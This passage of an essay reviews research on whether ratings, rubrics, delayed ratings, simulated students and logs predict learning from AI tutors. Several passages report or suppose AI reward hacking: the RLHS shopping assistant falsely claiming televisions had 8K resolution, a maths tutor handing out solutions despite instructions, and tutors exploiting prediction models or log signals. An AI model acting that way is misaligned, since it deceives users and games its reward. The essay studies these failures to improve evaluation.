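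This evidence supports having students attempt a problem before the tutor gives the answer, but not raising the tutor's score for every further refusal. A direct test would compare two tutors that ask the same opening questions, where one explains the step after two failed attempts and the other never explains it. If students learned more from the first tutor but raters scored the second higher, the objection would hold for that rubric. Until such a test is run, developers could tell raters what the student had already tried and ask them to judge whether the amount of help was right for that student.

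### A rubric built to predict gains

The best precedent for a rubric that predicts learning comes from human teaching. Gargani and Strong, who had helped run the earlier experiments on judging teachers, built a new rubric for classroom lessons. They started with 11 items, removed those that were rarely relevant or did not correlate with gains in pupils' test scores, and simplified the rest. Most rubrics are instead based on a theory of good teaching, and their designers assume that high scores correlate with learning.

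The six remaining items cover the lesson's objective, how the teacher delivers the material, the teacher's questions, the clarity of the concepts, the time pupils spend on the task and how well pupils understand. The last two are about the pupils, which sets this rubric apart from Google's. Raters need four hours of training. They work in pairs, watch the first 20 minutes of a maths lesson and score each item from one to three. They then discuss their scores and may revise them.

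In 2014, Gargani and Strong reported seven tests in which raters had to separate teachers whose pupils gained more from those whose pupils gained less. The table leaves out one test in which raters scored the same videos a second time.

| Teachers | Raters | Teachers sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 6 from the earlier experiments | One pair of undergraduates | 6 |
| 8 from the earlier experiments | Five pairs | 6, for every pair |
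| 27 new teachers | 3 research staff | 21 |
| The same 27 teachers | 6 science teachers | 19 |

The first two rows are weaker evidence than they look. The teachers in them had very different records, and Gargani and Strong were still revising the rubric while using the videos. They calculate a probability of 0.001 that all five pairs would do so well by chance, which assumes the pairs were independent. But all five watched the same eight teachers, so one or two teachers who happened to make an impression that matched their records could have helped every pair.

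The 27 new teachers provide a fairer test, because they were ordinary volunteers and some differed little in effectiveness. Guessing would have sorted about 14 of them correctly. The ratings correlated with pupils' gains that year at 0.40 for the first group of raters and 0.20 for the second. By the formula used earlier, the first group would pick the better of two teachers 63% of the time and the second group 56%. Older rubrics, some with more than ten times as many items, had correlations between 0.09 and 0.27.

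When Gargani and Strong combined the two groups' ratings, the correlation was 0.37. With 27 teachers, the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to 0.66, so the short rubric may be much better than the older ones or no better. The teachers also all worked in one Tennessee district, and the rubric's inventors tested it themselves.

Some education researchers object to the whole approach. In a 2014 review of another group's proposal for simpler rubrics, Whitcomb warned that cutting rubrics down may oversimplify teaching. Others doubt that calculations of pupils' gains are reliable, or think that test scores should not dominate how teachers are evaluated. Whitcomb's criticism matters less if a school only wants to predict test scores, but a great deal if it uses the rubric to tell teachers how to improve. A teacher could learn to announce an objective at the start of every lesson without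 teaching any better. An AI model trained on such a rubric would probably learn similar shortcuts much faster.

Developers could build a rubric for AI tutors in the same way. They would collect conversations from students who later took an unaided test, have raters score the conversations on many possible items, and keep the items that predicted test results after allowing for what each student knew at the start. They would then need to test the shortened rubric on new students and new AI models. If they tried 25 items unrelated to learning, about one would still appear to predict it by chance at the usual 5% significance threshold.

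Google's published work has not established how well ratings on its rubrics translate into learning. *LearnLM* describes the principles behind its rubric as widely accepted and based on evidence, but calls this link unclear. In 2025, *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* still listed it as a crucial open question.

### Trials of a highly rated tutor

Google has since tested its models with students. A British trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools. When a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform offered either a written hint or a chat with a tutor, who was either a person or LearnLM under a person's supervision.

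| Help received | Correct on second attempt at the same question | Correct on first question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with human supervision | 93.0% | 66.2% |

On the new question, LearnLM's lead over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, with a margin of error from −1.4 to +12.4 and an estimated 94% probability that LearnLM was better. Human tutors beat written hints by 26 points when pupils retried the same question, but by less than 5 points on the next topic. Anyone who judged tutors and hints by whether they fixed the immediate mistake would have greatly overestimated the difference in how pupils did on the next topic.

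*Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a larger trial in Sierra Leone. Google and its partner Fab AI randomly assigned 48 maths classes, with 1,763 students, to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their lessons or carry on as usual. In the Gemini lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with the AI, and the class then discussed what they had learned. After eight weeks, the Gemini classes scored 0.26 SD higher on an outside organisation's maths test (margin of error 0.03 to 0.49). The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists 1,637 students in the final data.

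Students who already knew more benefited more. For each SD a student started above average, the estimated gain was about 0.2 SD larger. A student one SD below average would have gained only about 0.06 SD. A rater who gives a conversation one score could easily miss this difference, because the same patient questioning may suit a strong student better than a weak one.

Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2%, much as the rubrics recommend. For most of the trial, students used Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that had won the arena. These facts alone don't show that the experts' ratings correctly predicted that students would learn from it.

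But the trial doesn't test that prediction, because the control classes had ordinary lessons instead of a lower-rated model. Suppose other classes had followed the same lesson plan with GPT-4o, which lost 82% of its contests with Gemini. They might have gained 0.10 SD, which would support the ratings, or 0.26 SD, which would mean the experts' preference made no difference to learning, or even 0.40 SD. Gemini's result would be the same in all three cases. The lesson plan, the work in pairs or the teachers' enthusiasm may also have produced much of the gain.

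The British trial has a similar gap. It compared LearnLM with human tutors and written hints, whereas the experts had rated LearnLM against other AI models. The supervising tutors also removed some of LearnLM's worst messages, so the trial's results partly reflect the tutors' judgment.

To test whether ratings predict learning, researchers would need to assign students to several tutors with different ratings and see whether students learned more from the higher-rated ones. If they assigned whole classes, detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between two models would take about 520 classes, judging by the margin of error and class sizes in Sierra Leone. They would need far fewer if they assigned students within each class, which is practical because two chatbots can look identical on screen. Researchers could also give one model several sets of instructions, including one that lets it hand out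 answers, so that the ratings would vary widely.

They could start with less effort by rating conversations from finished trials. A rubric that penalises giving answers away would almost certainly rank the guarded tutor above the plain chat in the Turkish trial, and the guided version of ChatGPT above the standard one. Both rankings match the exam results. The rubric would presumably also favour the guiding tutor whose students learned no more than those using ordinary ChatGPT, and that mismatch would count against the rubric. Three comparisons are too few to establish how well a rubric predicts learning, but raters who did not know the results could score many more.

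Even a rubric that ranked every tutor correctly might not reveal a learning loss, because a loss is measured against what students would have learned without the tutor. The guarded tutor in the Turkish trial would probably have earned high marks, yet its students did no better on the exam than those with textbooks. Raters can't score a textbook on how well it responds to a confused student. Researchers would need trials that include a group without AI to find the score below which a tutor does more harm than good, and that score might differ between strong and weak students.

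## Ratings given after a test or a delay

A better rubric only helps if raters can answer its questions when asked. A student who rates the full garden solution on Thursday night knows little beyond how clear it seemed. If the student gets a similar problem wrong in a quiz the following Tuesday, they have evidence about how much they learned that no rubric could have drawn out on Thursday. Developers could therefore ask the same question later, or after a test.

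### Shopping advice in hindsight

Someone who rates advice straight away has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself colours the guess. An assistant trained on these ratings can earn more by raising people's hopes than by helping them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to remove this incentive by showing raters the outcome first. (The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.)

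In the main task, a customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has three to choose from. The assistant can see every product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. After a short conversation, the customer buys one of the products or none. Ordinary preference training would collect the rating at this point. In the hindsight version, the customer learns whether the purchase has the required feature before giving the rating.

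An AI model played the customer, simulated the outcome of each purchase, and judged which of two assistants had served it better. The researchers trained small language models on about 10,000 of these judgments. When the judgments came before the outcome, training made the simulated customers more satisfied but their purchases worse. In one example, the resulting assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The assistant trained on judgments made after the simulated outcome correctly said that none of the three televisions had it.

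The researchers then tested both assistants on 200 people, with half using each. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again. The researchers scored each decision at −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on its price.

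| | Assistant trained on immediate judgments | Assistant trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost equally, although one had led them to much worse decisions. Once they learned the outcome, the ratings differed by more than a point. People's immediate ratings of the hindsight-trained assistant did correlate with how well they had chosen, presumably because it had told them the truth.

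Liang and colleagues tested this method on shopping advice and did not test it on learning. They also trained assistants to recommend restaurants and online courses, but choosing a course is closer to shopping than to studying. To apply the method to learning, someone would have to measure what a student has learned, whereas a shop can look up whether a television has 8K resolution.

Simulated outcomes are also harder to trust in teaching. The researchers argue that their method works even if the simulation contains errors, because nothing the assistant tells the customer can change the television. But a tutor's reply is supposed to change what the student knows, so a simulation of the student's learning has to take the reply into account. A tutor could therefore learn to write replies that produce good simulated results without teaching the student.

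### Four ways to delay a student's rating

With real students, the simplest design is to give a short unaided test before asking for the rating. The student reads the reply about the garden, closes it, and tries to find the side lengths of a rectangle that is 4 metres longer than it is wide and has an area of 60 square metres. The student then sees the correct answer and rates the reply. This should keep students from assuming they have learned a skill because the explanation was easy to follow.

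Ratings are probably more informative when students have seen their marked test. In the Turkish trial, students took the survey before their tests were marked, and their answers did not clearly reflect the loss in learning. Even a marked test doesn't show what a student would have scored after a different reply, so a weak student may blame a good hint and a strong one may credit a useless solution. A test on the same evening also doesn't measure what the student will forget by the exam.

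Students could instead explain the idea in their own words before rating, with the reply hidden. A student might solve the rectangle problem by noticing that 6 times 10 is 60 but struggle to explain how to turn the description into an equation. Writing an explanation can show the student this gap without a teacher's help. It won't reveal a misunderstanding the student is confident about, since a wrong explanation can feel just as good to write.

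Eleftheriou and colleagues came close to testing this with the chatbot that made users explain its answers back. But explaining was part of the lesson, so it may have changed how much people learned as well as how they judged it. A cleaner experiment would have everyone write an explanation, and randomly assign half to rate the reply before writing and half to rate it after. Any difference in the ratings would come from the order.

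In a third design, students estimate how many of ten similar problems they could solve tomorrow, and how many they could solve if they had used a textbook instead. Unlike a thumbs-up, this gives a comparison. But most students have tried only one of the two methods, so their estimate for the other is a guess, and Contractor and Reyes's control group guessed far too high. Trying both may not be enough either, as the pupils in the English reading study showed. One advantage over a rating is that a developer can compare the first estimate with a real test score and find out which students are too optimistic.

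Finally, students could rate the reply again days later. Gebreegziabher and colleagues built a browser extension called BITE to collect such delayed ratings. After a chat on one of nine topics, including homework and travel, BITE asks the user to rate qualities such as accuracy, relevance and trust. It then searches the user's Gmail for a related email, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about a trip. If it finds one, it shows the user the old conversation and asks whether they would now rate it differently. It also asks the user to share their browsing history from the time in between, which may help explain a change of mind.

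Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 conversations and fell in 32 of them. Of the five qualities rated, only trust showed a statistically significant change, and it barely met the threshold (p = 0.045). When five qualities are tested, at least one such result would appear by chance about one time in five. Asking people whether they would change a rating may also encourage them to change it.

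Homework made up 69% of the conversations that BITE captured, so students would evidently have plenty to rate. But the rating questions didn't cover learning, and the study included no unaided test. Emails are also better evidence that someone has booked a hotel than that they have taken an exam. After reading several papers on the subject, one participant raised their accuracy and relevance ratings for a chat about a school project. The higher ratings are useful evidence about the chat's accuracy, but the participant might have learned the material from the papers.

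A school could ask for the second rating when it returns a marked test. This would combine the benefits of testing and waiting, because the student would know the result and have had time to forget the material. But by then the student may have studied from several other sources and be unable to tell which helped.

### Rewarding a tutor for the student's success

A developer can also reward an AI tutor for what the student does next instead of for its ratings. Training takes thousands of conversations, so researchers usually use an AI model to simulate the student.

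Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small tutor this way. The tutor and a simulated student discuss a maths problem for up to 16 turns, and the student then attempts the problem several times. Other AI models judge whether the tutor gave the solution away or was unhelpful in some other way. The tutor receives

reward = share of correct attempts − penalty, if any judge objects

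The researchers varied the penalty and tested each resulting tutor on 500 new problems. The table's middle column shows how much more often the student solved a problem after the conversation than before it.

| Tutor | Rise in problems solved | Conversations that gave the solution away |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
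| Penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

With no penalty, the tutor learned to supply the answer, despite instructions not to, because that was the easiest way to get correct attempts. The student could still see the conversation while attempting the problem, so the reward measured assisted performance. Hiding the conversation wouldn't have helped, because the student model never changes during training and would be exactly as good at maths as before. A better reward might leave the conversation visible but change the problem, so that an explanation of the method would still help but the answer "5 metres by 8" would not. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a delayed test on new problems would measure learning better, and that they did not validate the method with real students.

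Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, collected several possible tutor replies at each point in a conversation. A prediction model estimated how likely the student's next answer was to be correct after each reply, and GPT-4o scored each reply on a teaching rubric. The researchers weighted the two scores equally and trained a small model to prefer the replies that did best. According to the prediction model, students would answer correctly 65% of the time after the trained tutor's replies, compared with 49% after GPT-4o's and 45% after human tutors'. Since the same model had guided the training, the tutor may have learned to exploit the prediction model's mistakes.

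The tutor improved mainly by asking more manageable questions. In one conversation, a student was working out the profit on strawberries that a seller buys at $50 a dozen and sells at $30 a half-dozen. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and told the student to recalculate the total. The trained tutor asked for $50 divided by 2, which raised the predicted chance of a correct answer from 59% to 84%. Breaking a problem into steps can be good teaching, but a tutor could keep increasing this reward until it asked only for calculations the student could already do.

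Two university students also ranked replies by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer. On average they favoured the trained tutor, but their rankings hardly agreed, with a correlation of 0.06. Many of the replies were close in quality, and two volunteers are a small sample. Still, they had to predict only the student's next message, which should be easier than predicting a test result a week later.

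No students took part in the study, although that paper's title refers to student learning outcomes. GPT-3.5 played every student in the conversations the researchers used, so the tutor learned to get correct answers from GPT-3.5.

A tutor can be trained with a simulated student without being rewarded for the student's success. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated student with an explicit record of which skills it has mastered, but rewards the tutor according to an AI judge's scores for eight qualities, such as Socratic guidance and emotional support. The reward therefore reflects learning only if those scores predict it.

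In *Beyond Direct Answering*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) also rewarded a tutor for its style, but tested it on an outcome. The tutor had to lead a simulated child to state a scientific idea without using the key terms first. Training increased its success from 9 of 30 questions to 19. When the researchers also penalised the tutor for using key terms too early, it succeeded on 13. With 30 questions, chance could explain the difference between 13 and 19, and the penalty in the maths experiment had the intended effect.

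### Do simulated students learn as people do?

All of these methods depend on simulated students responding to teaching roughly as real ones would. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared simulated students with real ones, using nearly 2,000 maths tutoring conversations between pupils and human tutors. They stopped a conversation partway through, had an AI model write the pupil's next message, and compared it with what the pupil had written. One of their prompts was a lightly edited version of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' prompt for their simulated student.

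When the real pupil made a mistake, GPT-4.1 with this prompt made the same mistake 2% of the time. Smaller models that the researchers trained on real conversations did so 5% to 8% of the time. Even when GPT-4.1 had a summary of how the pupil behaved in that same conversation, it repeated the mistake only 19% of the time.

Reproducing a pupil's exact mistake is a demanding standard, since the same pupil might well make a different mistake on another day. The prompted models gave correct answers too often, which is a more serious problem for training tutors because almost any hint looks effective when the student usually gets the next step right. The models' messages were also longer and more polished than the pupils'. When a tutor asked whether one pupil was ready to enter an answer, the pupil typed "yes", while a model wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D."

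Training a model on real student records helps it predict what individual students will do. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on many students' records, then adapted a copy to each of 60 individuals in chess, English writing and maths. In chess, the copies predicted a player's move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 when it was given the player's history and asked to imitate the player.

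The evidence on how these simulated students respond to teaching is much weaker. The researchers showed each one a mistake and a tutor's guidance, then counted how often it gave the correct answer. The simulated maths students answered correctly 92% of the time. But an AI model wrote the guidance for maths and chess, and the real students never read it, so their success rate with it is unknown. A simulated student who understood every hint immediately would get a perfect score on this measure. The researchers chose the measure because a simulated student who ignores guidance can't help to train a tutor, but real students do ignore guidance.

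Yang and colleagues then trained a chess tutor, rewarding it when its guidance led a simulated player to a better move. Eight competitive players found no misleading errors in 90.5% of the tutor's replies, up from 75.7% before this training, and rated its guidance 3.31 out of 5, up from 2.99. So the evidence for this outcome-based reward also consists of ratings by outside experts. Yang and colleagues did not test whether anyone became better at chess, and they left remembering and forgetting to future research.

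*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that whether a simulated student is valid depends on stating explicitly what it knows and how it learns. Adak and colleagues add that a simulation can be valid for one purpose and not for another. For instance, a model that makes realistic algebra mistakes could give a new teacher good practice but still wrongly predict which explanations pupils remember.

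Researchers could check this using completed trials. For example, they could give simulated students the plain chat, the guarded tutor or the textbook from the Turkish trial to practise with, and then set them the same exam. To reproduce the 17% loss, the simulated students would probably have to copy answers without reading them. Most language models process every word of a reply and aren't subject to boredom, so simulated students built on them might well do best after seeing full solutions.

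### Copying and answer requests in the logs

Conversation logs record what real students do, at almost no extra cost. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* scored 500 university conversations for signs such as answer-seeking, resistance to hints and the use of assignment questions. In a course with an unrestricted assistant, 92% of conversations were mostly answer-seeking, compared with 66.5% for tools designed to guide students. Yet conversations with the unrestricted assistant scored slightly higher for engagement, so a developer who measured only engagement would have preferred that assistant.

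The researchers also applied their measures to 100 conversations in which students had rated each response. Satisfaction had no detectable relationship with any of the measures, and its correlation with answer-seeking was almost exactly zero. A sample of 100 could miss a true correlation of up to about 0.2, but the conversation logs contained information that the ratings did not.

Some of these signals are unreliable. In one medical sciences course, the automated check classified 72% of conversations as assignment-related, while human readers classified only 7% that way. Students in that course were practising with past exam questions, which look much like homework. The scores for answer-seeking were more reliable, correlating at 0.72 with a human reader's.

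The study had no test scores, so it can't show that the answer-seekers learned less. Some of them may only have been checking finished work. Training an assistant on a log signal could also make the signal meaningless. For example, an assistant rewarded for receiving fewer requests for answers could put the answer in its first reply.

### Ratings from everyone, tests for a few

Ratings and logs are cheap to collect, but unaided tests measure how much students have learned. A developer could therefore collect ratings on every response and test a random sample of students. The following example uses invented numbers.

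A homework service has 60,000 students learning quadratic equations. It randomly assigns 20,000 to a tutor that answers at once, 20,000 to a tutor that starts with hints, and 20,000 to textbook exercises only. Students with a tutor rate every response thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A week later, the service draws 1,000 students at random from each group and gives them a supervised test without AI. The samples include students who never opened their tutor, because they don't appear in the ratings or logs. Test scores have a standard deviation of 20 points.

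| | Answers at once | Hints first | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who gave mostly thumbs-up | 80% | 60% | – |
| Their average test score | 52 | 58 | – |
| Average score of the other students | 42 | 48 | – |
| Average score of the whole group | 50 | 54 | 53 |

With 1,000 students in each group, chance typically moves the difference between two averages by about 0.9 points. The tutor that answers at once therefore caused a learning loss of about 3 points compared with the textbook. The other tutor's one-point lead over the textbook could be due to chance.

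Next, the service checks whether the ratings predicted these results. It should compare the two tutors' groups, since the students didn't choose their tutor. Students of the tutor with more thumbs-up scored 4 points lower than the other tutor's students, so the ratings favour the wrong tutor. Pooling the 2,000 tested students who had a tutor would make the ratings look weakly useful, because satisfied students scored 8.6 points higher than the rest, a correlation of about 0.2. But that correlation could arise simply because students who are good at maths tend both to like their tutor and to do well in the test.

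Comparing one pair of tutors tests the ratings only once. The service could repeat the comparison with 20 pairs, using different models and instructions. If the tutors in each pair differ by about 0.2 standard deviations, 392 tests per tutor will almost always show which is better. The 15,680 tests would cost about $53,000 at the price of Liu and colleagues' online sessions, and supervision would add to the cost. If the tutor with more thumbs-up was better in 15 of the 20 pairs, the service would have good evidence that the ratings are useful, because guessing would do at least that well only about 2% of the time. If that tutor was better in only 5 pairs, the service would have reason to pick the tutor with fewer thumbs-up.

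The same test scores could be used to evaluate other easy-to-collect signals, such as ratings given after a marked quiz, teachers' scores on a rubric, or the share of students who attempt a problem before seeing the answer. The service would have to keep checking whichever signal did best, because a tutor trained on that signal may learn to raise it without teaching more, as the maths tutor did by giving its simulated student the solution. Comparing test scores from about 400 students using each new version with those from 400 using the textbook would detect a loss of 0.2 standard deviations about four times in five.
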